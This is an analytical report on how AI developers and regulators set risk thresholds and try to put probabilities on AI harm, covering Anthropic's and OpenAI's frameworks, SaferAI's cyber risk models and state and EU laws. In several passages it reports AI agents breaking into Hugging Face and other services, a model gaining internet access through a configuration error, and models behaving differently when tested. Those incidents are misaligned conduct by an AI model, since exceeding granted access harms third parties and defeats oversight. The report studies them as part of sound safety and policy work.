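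Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many readers thought, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that an AI model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. JPMorgan's traders had a similar reason to prefer a risk model that brought them back under their limit. Nobody has shown that Anthropic misjudged an AI model because of this incentive.

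Anthropic replaced the pause with two public documents. One is a roadmap of safety goals, which the company will grade itself on but does not regard as hard commitments. The other is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. Each report must explain the threats and safeguards and assess the overall risk. Anthropic says the reports "quantify risk", but neither that description nor the policy announcement includes a probability or a binding maximum. An earlier report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage human work, described that risk in words, as very low but not negligible. In 1983, American intelligence agencies used a scale on which "very low" covered everything below 10 percent.

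Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, because they preferred an honest account of constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework". Version 3.0 required outside review of a report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report.

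Anthropic amended the policy three times in the next three months. In April it clarified that the threshold for AI research concerned the speed of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers, and that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The amendment on outside review matters most here because it lets someone other than the company's managers decide when its reasoning needs checking.

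### "Holistic judgment" at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 framework to comply with American and European laws, and kept its older *Preparedness Framework* alongside it. The new framework quantifies severity, and the risks it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI also writes that it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But its sections on analyzing and accepting risks contain neither probability estimates nor probability limits. The tiers describe capabilities. OpenAI says the cyberattack tiers are meant to "quantify" what a model can do, but it defines the highest tier in words, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Whether a model has reached a tier depends on test results and "a holistic judgment based on the totality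 of available evidence". xAI's June framework ends in a similar "overall judgment".

OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, though it presents this as an example of its caution rather than a fixed duty. Such a rule makes a threshold usable even when tests are ambiguous. But the company may impose expensive safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, and it will have to do so more often as models improve and it becomes harder to rule out that they have crossed a threshold.

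### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a category such as cybersecurity until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

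On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was developing, might have critical cyber capabilities. During recent testing, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

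OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Staff who receive a highest-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

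Astra shows that a capability threshold can change expensive decisions without an estimate of the probability of harm, and even without proof that the model has crossed the threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face was also pushing OpenAI toward stricter security, so the threshold alone may not have been enough. OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not pause as well, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause.

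By contrast, an actual failure prompted the autumn pause, as accidents had prompted changes at the NRC and NASA. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and training resumed on October 1. No one had published an estimate of the odds of such an escape.

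During the pause, on September 28, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

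*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, describes how the guidelines assign several people to challenge the argument for a training run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument, and a new problem that could invalidate it triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

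These rules require stricter review than the NRC gave its reactor study in 1975, when a few staff members spent two weeks on parts of it. But the dissenter and the reviewers with vetoes all work for OpenAI. A safety case also does not have to include a probability, so two reviewers could agree that a run is "safe enough" with very different odds in mind, as Kent's colleagues did when they approved the phrase "a serious possibility".

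By November OpenAI had added safety cases to its wider procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. Elsewhere, OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work that would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", without saying how much risk that would be. It has also proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards before passing agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the exact threshold is still undecided, but one proposed measure of progress is how well a model predicts text, which would again tie the limit to a model's abilities.

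### Fifty deaths, but how likely?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the source of OpenAI's severity figure. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's figure mentions only deaths, so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's.

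SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk gives a number for severity but describes the probability only as "material". One company might read that as a yearly chance of one in 100 and another as one in a million. The definition also treats 51 deaths and 5 million deaths alike, whereas the curve Kaplan and Garrick recommended would give a separate probability for each. The thresholds that the law requires companies to describe are again capability thresholds.

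Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write vaguely, because a prosecutor could more easily prove that a model had answered two restricted questions in 20 than that its risk was not "acceptable". xAI removed the two figures from its framework six months after the law took effect. It gave no reason, and may simply have rewritten the document to follow the European rules, whose terms it now uses.

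The European Union's rules come closest to requiring a probability. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. But the estimates may be in words, such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact, and the Code sets no maximum probability or severity. Signatories choose their own risk tiers, which they must define by capabilities and may supplement with risk estimates. They must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, have outsiders test their models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and fine companies.

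New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a higher harm threshold than California's, at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That version also banned companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The ban would have been a binding risk threshold, but it did not specify a probability. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

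Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires such audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. But unless the company has stated how much risk it accepts, the auditor has no figure for judging whether the tests and safeguards were strict enough.

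## Attempts to put probabilities on AI harm, 2024 to 2026

AI companies have mostly avoided risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes them as hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Several research groups have tried to estimate those risks anyway. SaferAI, the group that scored the companies' safety policies, has made the most detailed attempt.

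### From 100 attackers to a yearly loss

SaferAI began with a small trial, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which experts used results on one benchmark, a standard test for AI models, to estimate one quantity in a risk model. In December 2025 the group published the full procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to cyberattacks in six steps.

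The analysts first choose scenarios, since nobody can model every attack. They combine types of attacker, target and method, and keep the combinations that are realistic, have been common and might become worse with AI. Murray and colleagues chose nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

Next they split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The third step is to estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Take an invented case with 100 attackers who make 10 attempts each. Two percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is

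100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million a year.

The 2 percent is itself a product of several probabilities, because an attacker must get through every stage of an attack. If attackers get through the first stage 40 percent of the time, the second 25 percent of the time after passing the first, and the third 20 percent of the time after passing both, they succeed 2 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02). Reactor engineers multiply probabilities along an event tree in the same way, but they have test records for their pumps, whereas attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Murray and colleagues relied on figures from police, government agencies and security companies, and had one expert review each baseline.

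The fourth step is to pick an indicator, a measurable sign of what an AI model can do. The analysts considered about two dozen benchmarks and chose two that AI models were still far from solving completely. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them.

In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor again, on the assumption that attackers have an AI model able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Suppose they think that such a model would attract 50 more attackers and raise the success rate of the last stage from 20 to 30 percent. An attempt now succeeds 3 percent of the time, and the expected loss becomes

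150 × 10 × 0.03 × $500,000 = $22.5 million a year.

The experts also give a range around each estimate, and the last step combines these ranges. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible yearly losses. The analysts can also calculate how much each factor contributed to the increase. Here the number of attackers and the success rate both rose by half, so they contributed equally.

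### Nine models and nine experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. One scenario required about 50 such sets of answers from each expert. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and revised them. SaferAI says this took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

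That was enough for one scenario, in which criminals encrypt a small company's data and demand a ransom. For the other eight, the analysts had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Most of the study's results are therefore an AI model's estimates of how much AI helps attackers.

The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would generally raise it further. No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios.

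In the remaining two, ransom attacks on large companies and espionage by states, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the upper end of a lopsided range lowers the expected loss even if the best guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues suspect that both the hindrance and the narrower ranges contributed, so some of the reduction probably came from the way the AI model answered.

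On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70 percent too low, the estimated total would be 97 percent too low. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI model's.

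The humans also made mistakes. One put the figure for AI-assisted attackers at a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Nobody can say how well calibrated either group was, because no data connect benchmark scores with the results of real attacks. SaferAI has not yet checked its models against records of real incidents.

The group also lists its assumption that the factors are independent as a limitation. The method allows for some connections, since the chance of completing each stage assumes success in the previous one, and drawing from one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's answers together. Otherwise the factors vary separately. In the invented case, suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be very useful, giving 200 attackers a 4 percent success rate, or useless, leaving 100 attackers with 2 percent. The averages are still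 150 attackers and 3 percent, from which the usual calculation gives an expected loss of $22.5 million. The correct figure is $25 million, halfway between $40 million and $10 million. If more attackers instead meant a lower success rate for each, the same averages could give $20 million.

Expected loss is also a poor measure of disaster risk. Twenty successful attacks a year that cost $500,000 each and one billion-dollar attack per century both average $10 million a year, but only the billion-dollar attack comes near the level of damage that California's frontier AI law addresses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, very large losses need a separate model, and that decision makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a given amount.

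Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and cautiously recommend them for setting priorities. They were more prudent than the NRC, which praised its reactor study in 1975 and took more than three years to attach a comparable warning. The AI estimates are going out of date quickly. The best models had solved about 60 percent of the Cybench benchmark when Murray and colleagues did their work, but in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 93 percent by July 2026 and rejected the benchmark as too easy.

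### Asking for the total instead

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this multiplication helps. He would instead describe a new AI model in full to cybersecurity experts and ask them how much damage it is likely to cause in a year. They could then use everything they know about the model, which is far more than two benchmark scores. He thought modeling contributed much more to risk estimates for reactors than it could to estimates for cyberattacks.

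Roger's main objection was that SaferAI's models leave out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. In the invented case, a higher success rate makes each attempt more profitable. If that attracted 300 attackers instead of 150, the loss would be $45 million. If the victims instead spent enough on security to push the success rate back to 2 percent, the loss would be $15 million. Attackers may also run out of easy targets, governments may step in, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software. Roger argued that, unlike a fixed formula, experts who estimate the total can take such things into account.

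The SaferAI researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. They cited a standard textbook on expert elicitation, which reports decades-old studies in which people estimated better after breaking a question into parts. Two experts asked for a total may disagree only because they are picturing different attacks. A model with separate factors also shows where the risk comes from, so defenders can decide what to fix.

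Roger doubted that agreement was a good sign. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and SaferAI has settled that question for them by choosing the formula. The researchers conceded that the formula's fixed structure was probably its biggest weakness at present, and that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the benefit of asking narrower questions. They could add links between factors, but experts would then have to estimate those too. The ransom scenario has ten factors, and ten factors make 45 pairs, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out. SaferAI would like to ask experts for totals as well as parts and use each to check the other, but has lacked the time and money.

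Both sides are partly right, because they want the number for different purposes. A security team choosing which defense to improve can learn more from a breakdown, even a rough one. A regulator checking whether the total exceeds a limit has less use for the breakdown, and for that purpose Roger's criticism is serious. But a total that an expert estimates directly is hard to audit, because a reviewer can't see which assumption to challenge.

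In a survey published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. The median rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI had that ability but there were also strict safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Over ten years, a risk of 0.3 percent a year amounts to about a 3 percent chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5 percent a year to about 14 percent.

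No one can soon check whether 1.5 percent is right, but the specialists' forecast of when AI would do so well on the test has already proved badly wrong. Most did not expect this before 2030, but the institute reported that an OpenAI model had done it by the spring of 2025. That error is a reason for caution about the rest of their answers, though it does not show that their risk estimates were wrong too. As with the choice between pump designs, the comparison between 1.5 and 0.4 percent is more reliable than either figure alone.

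### Bands and networks

SaferAI's cyber models start from known attacks. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to cover the whole range of harm in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They point out that engineers can divide a power system into components and combine their failure rates, but cannot do this with a modern AI model. The model may also fail in ways that nobody included in the analysis.

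Their assessors therefore begin with a model's capabilities, knowledge and tools, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backward from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, which may span a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a "risk report card". Bands suit the quality of the evidence and are good enough to rank risks that differ greatly. But an assessor who puts a risk between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year cannot say whether it exceeds a limit of one in 5,000.

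*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks to calculate the probability that a threat passes a threshold at which someone must act. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities, one for every combination of its causes. SaferAI also draws its attack scenarios as Bayesian networks, but it holds defenses constant, while the Berkeley researchers want to include them.

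An invented example shows what this output looks like. Suppose that yearly losses from phishing could pass some limit, and that the chance depends on whether AI writes convincing messages and whether companies have strong filters:

| | Weak filters | Strong filters |
|---|---|---|
| AI messages convince people | 40% | 10% |
| AI messages do not | 5% | 1% |

If the messages are 80 percent likely to be convincing and the filters 50 percent likely to be strong, the chance of passing the limit is

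0.8 × (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%) + 0.2 × (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1%) ≈ 21%.

If companies improve their filters enough to make them 80 percent likely to be strong, the chance falls to about 13 percent. A rule requiring an outside audit above 15 percent would apply before the improvement but not after. New test results would change the probabilities in the same way.

Each added yes-or-no cause doubles the size of a table, so an effect with ten causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and for AI most of them would come from experts. The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network also cannot form a loop, so it has trouble with the problem Roger raised, where attacks provoke better defenses, which then change the attacks. The Berkeley researchers work through phishing as a case study but do not propose a definite threshold.

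### One floor for every company

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' differently worded thresholds into common minimum standards. They started from expected harm, used SaferAI's method, and got a different kind of result in each of the three fields they examined.

The cyberattack analysis started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divided this cost among ten kinds of attack and estimated that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use it. To bring that below $1 billion, a company would have to restrict access so tightly that attackers got only about 1.5 percent as much use out of the model as they would with open access.

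Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are rough. They chose most of the inputs themselves and set the baseline for the ten kinds of attack to total $500 billion. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from many small crimes, which defenders' own AI may prevent. Their comparison with $1 billion is also inexact, because California's law applies that figure to a single incident rather than a year's total. If their other inputs are roughly right, the added harm is still well above $1 billion across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime.

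Anterola and colleagues based their proposed floor on a capability threshold, not on this calculation. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. Earlier models had never finished the attack, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview in six. The researchers say the rule would stand even if their harm figures changed.

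The rule lets a model pass on one lucky run, which it was meant to prevent. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and with the type of interval it uses, a single success is enough. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of runs has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 92 percent chance in 50, so whoever sets the number of runs largely decides whether such a model passes. Requiring a minimum success rate would reduce this problem, though someone would have to justify the rate.

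For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not set a usable floor. Analysts can use records of cybercrime to correct bad estimates, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can learn from past cases how many people try, how often they succeed or how many victims to expect. There is also no single test that covers the whole process, is still hard enough for AI models and has the confidence of outside experts. Describing this missing evidence instead of inventing a number was probably the most useful thing Anterola and colleagues could have done.

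The third floor concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it does not include harm. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one, which is one year more than normal. OpenAI's is five times the normal speed for several months. If that means three months, it amounts to 1.25 years of progress in a quarter of a year, which is also one year more than normal. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose five times the normal speed for at least three months, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than the Anthropic model released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of about 16. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as normal, below the proposed fivefold threshold.

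### Who has used the estimates

The five approaches produce results that a company or regulator could use in different ways:

| Approach | Output | What it could be compared with |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyber models | Expected yearly loss from one kind of attack, with a range | A limit on average losses |
| PRA adapted to AI | Bands of likelihood and severity | A limit that falls outside the band |
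| Berkeley's Bayesian networks | Probability that a threat passes a threshold | A maximum probability |
| Harmonized thresholds | A test result for cyberattacks and a speed for AI progress | A limit on capability |
| Epidemic survey | Yearly probability of an epidemic under stated conditions | A limit for the whole world, but not for one AI model |

There is no public evidence that any of these attempts has changed a decision at an AI company or a regulator. They are recent, and companies seldom explain their decisions in full. The Forecasting Research Institute has given no details of its influence on AI companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the epidemic survey affected those companies' decisions. Wisakanto and colleagues offer their workbook to developers and regulators, but neither group is publicly known to have relied on it. Anterola and colleagues note that no existing body could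 enforce the common thresholds across companies.

SaferAI has come closest to finding a regular user for its method. It says it has begun helping government AI safety institutes and the European Commission build their own risk models. It also leads the risk modeling in a consortium that studies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the EU's AI Act. Both roles introduce the method to people who have a legal reason to want risk estimates, though neither is evidence that a regulator has acted on one.

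In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a companion to SaferAI's cyber study, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest how regulators might use such numbers. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and the regulator would compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for release. They would pair this modeling with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, as all five industries they studied do, including nuclear power and finance. They admit that today's AI systems are too opaque for such guarantees, and they leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

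European law already creates some demand. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define which methods qualify. Jackson and colleagues report that specialists have not agreed on this either. Their paper on open problems draws on a workshop with 22 experts and includes authors from both SaferAI and the Berkeley group.

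## What the earlier cases predict for AI risk thresholds

The EU now asks AI companies for risk estimates, but specialists do not agree on how to make them. Reactor owners and banks once faced similar demands, and their history suggests five predictions about AI. The predictions cover the period to the end of 2030, and their percentages are rough judgments based on about half a dozen cases.

| Prediction | Main earlier case | What would count against it | Confidence |
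|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will state how severe a harm must be to count, but will not bind themselves to a maximum probability | The NRC's refusal to write its health goals into Part 53 | A leading developer promises to withhold any model whose estimated risk exceeds a stated probability | 85% |
| Risk numbers will help people compare options before they serve as absolute limits | The NRC's instructions to its staff in 1979 | Someone enforces an absolute limit before anyone has publicly used a risk comparison to choose a safeguard | 80% |
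| If a company's own risk number decides releases or costs, it will drift downward until regulators impose a formula or floor | JPMorgan's VaR model and banks' operational-loss models | Outsiders recalculate the number for several years and find no lean toward low figures | 65% |
| Practices that depend on a few sponsors will lapse when those people leave | The intelligence agencies' prediction market | A practice with no legal duty or permanent office behind it lasts two years after its sponsors leave | 60% |
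| Lasting use will follow an accident or an outside demand, such as a mandatory audit | Three Mile Island and Challenger | A company adopts probabilities unprompted and still uses them under new leaders | 75% |

### Severity without odds

Defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths doesn't commit a company to anything that a test could show it has violated. A limit on the probability of catastrophe is riskier for the company, because an estimate can exceed the limit before anyone is harmed, and the company must then hold back a product over a figure its own analysts distrust. The NRC's commissioners refused to make such a limit binding even though American reactors had decades of failure records, so AI companies are unlikely to adopt one voluntarily.

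In 2026 this held more clearly for probabilities than for severities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated both the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk of their helping with known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk of helping with new kinds of weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic also gave no figure for severity. It used "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as one example, and left the figures in California's law to separate compliance documents. OpenAI did give a figure, 50 deaths, but took it from that law. Companies may therefore state severities mainly where a legislature has already chosen the number.

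Nobody with much influence is pressing for a maximum probability either. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules but wanted them to be "capability-based". For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements. They list five qualities that participants generally agreed a threshold should have, such as being verifiable by outsiders and enforceable by governments. Being quantitative is not on the list, although the survey asked about it.

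### Ten percent at a time

Comparisons should come first because an error that affects two options equally largely cancels out. Anthropic's February report already contains one, in which the company gives priority to kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50 percent or more. The company doesn't give the starting likelihood, so a reader can't tell whether the increase is from one in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000 or from 10 percent to 15. The relative increase is enough to decide which threat to work on first, but not whether the total risk is acceptable.

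A clearer sign would be a published comparison that settled a choice between safeguards. For example, OpenAI could estimate how much less likely an escape is with its new monitoring than with a cheaper version, even if it could not estimate the absolute probability of an escape.

However, comparisons need a test that can still detect a difference. In August, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of an internal model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

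Thresholds based on a model's added risk can hide a rising total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns about this "marginal risk", which is measured relative to some baseline. Developers choose different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's, and the baselines move. If each new model adds 10 percent to the risk from the best one already on sale, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6, although nobody approved an increase of more than 10 percent. The NRC guards against this by checking a plant's total risk before it considers any but the smallest increases, but AI companies have no agreed total to check.

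### Which errors get fixed

A risk number can drift downward without anyone lying. Suppose a company's estimate contains eight errors. Four make it too high and four make it too low, each by the same ratio, so that they cancel. Correcting an error of the first kind multiplies the estimate by 0.8, and correcting one of the second kind multiplies it by 1.25. If the estimate is holding up a release, staff will look hardest for reasons why it is too high. If they find all four of those errors but only two of the others, the new estimate is

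0.8⁴ × 1.25² = 0.64

times the old one. It has fallen by 36 percent, and every correction was right.

Schuett and colleagues report that most participants in the survey of AI experts agreed that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold, "whether intentionally or unintentionally".

No leading developer is known to make releases depend on its own estimate of the probability of harm, so 2026 offers only indirect evidence, from a developer that raised its risk ratings. In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) adds that the company also revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after it disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to catch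 dangerous requests. The higher ratings did not oblige Anthropic to pause anything, because it had dropped that commitment in February. This fits the theory's prediction that people can more easily report a higher risk when they have nothing to lose by doing so, but simple honesty would produce the same result.

An estimate may also fall because the risk has fallen, as the Zion nuclear plant's core damage frequency did when its owner changed the plant. A fair check would therefore hold the AI model and its safeguards fixed and measure how often a change of method lowers the estimate. The 65 percent in the table covers only the drift. The Basel Committee accepted banks' operational-loss models in 2004 and did not propose abolishing them until 2016, so a formula or floor for AI could easily come after 2030.

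### When the sponsors leave

The departure of sponsors explained few of the earlier cases well, so this prediction gets the lowest confidence of the five.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a good test of whether the practice can outlast the people who introduced it. The second report, 186 pages long, came out on time on August 14, but this shows little about what will happen without those people, because they introduced the reports less than six months earlier. Anthropic has given the practice some outside support by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, using some unpublished Anthropic material. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

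The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of the reports at first but was now grateful for information that the company "did not have to disclose". Because these disclosures are voluntary, the company could stop making them. If the people responsible for the policy left and more than a year then passed between reports, that would support the prediction.

According to 卜, OpenAI makes the leader of a training run directly responsible for the run's safety case and counts this in the leader's performance review. That gives the next leader a reason to continue the practice, but a company can change its performance reviews at any time.

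### How companies answered the incidents of 2026

On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to AI agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and later reported that they had also reached a customer of Modal Labs and a user's account at a third service.

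A rough probability might have helped the staff on call. Suppose stopping and rerunning the test would have cost $50,000 and a break-in $10 million. Stopping would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above one in 200, and someone could believe that while still thinking a break-in unlikely.

On July 30, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its models, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It describes changes to both security and training. OpenAI responded with its training pauses, tighter security and safety-case guidelines, so both companies relied mainly on containment and better oversight. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" was the closest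 either came to revising a probability.

Three Mile Island and Challenger had seemed to confirm earlier risk estimates. The incidents of 2026 instead vindicated the people who wanted stronger containment, because no published estimate had given the odds that a model under test would break into another company. A few months is also too short a time to judge the effect of those incidents, since American reactor engineers did not have a full guide to probabilistic risk assessment until four years after Three Mile Island.

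### Where the analogy breaks

A plant owner can look up how often similar pumps have failed over nearly two decades. An AI model has no separate parts with their own failure records, and its developer replaces it within months. By the time analysts had a year of data on Claude Opus 4.6, the featured model in Anthropic's February report, the company would be using another model. Unlike floods, attackers also adapt, so a criminal blocked by one AI safeguard will try to get past another. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells training teams to watch for this.

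These differences make absolute estimates even less reliable for AI than for reactors. But AI has two advantages. The first is that developers can repeat a test 100,000 times at little cost. If a model never misbehaves in that many independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident that its rate of misbehavior under the same conditions is below 3 in 100,000. A reactor would have to operate for 100,000 years to provide as much evidence about its yearly risk.

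AI companies also have many near misses to learn from. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed at least seven cases of unauthorized access or action by models in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that companies can count incidents across very large sets of records, but that the resulting rate depends heavily on which records they search. The company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the larger search included many runs in which a break-in was hardly possible.

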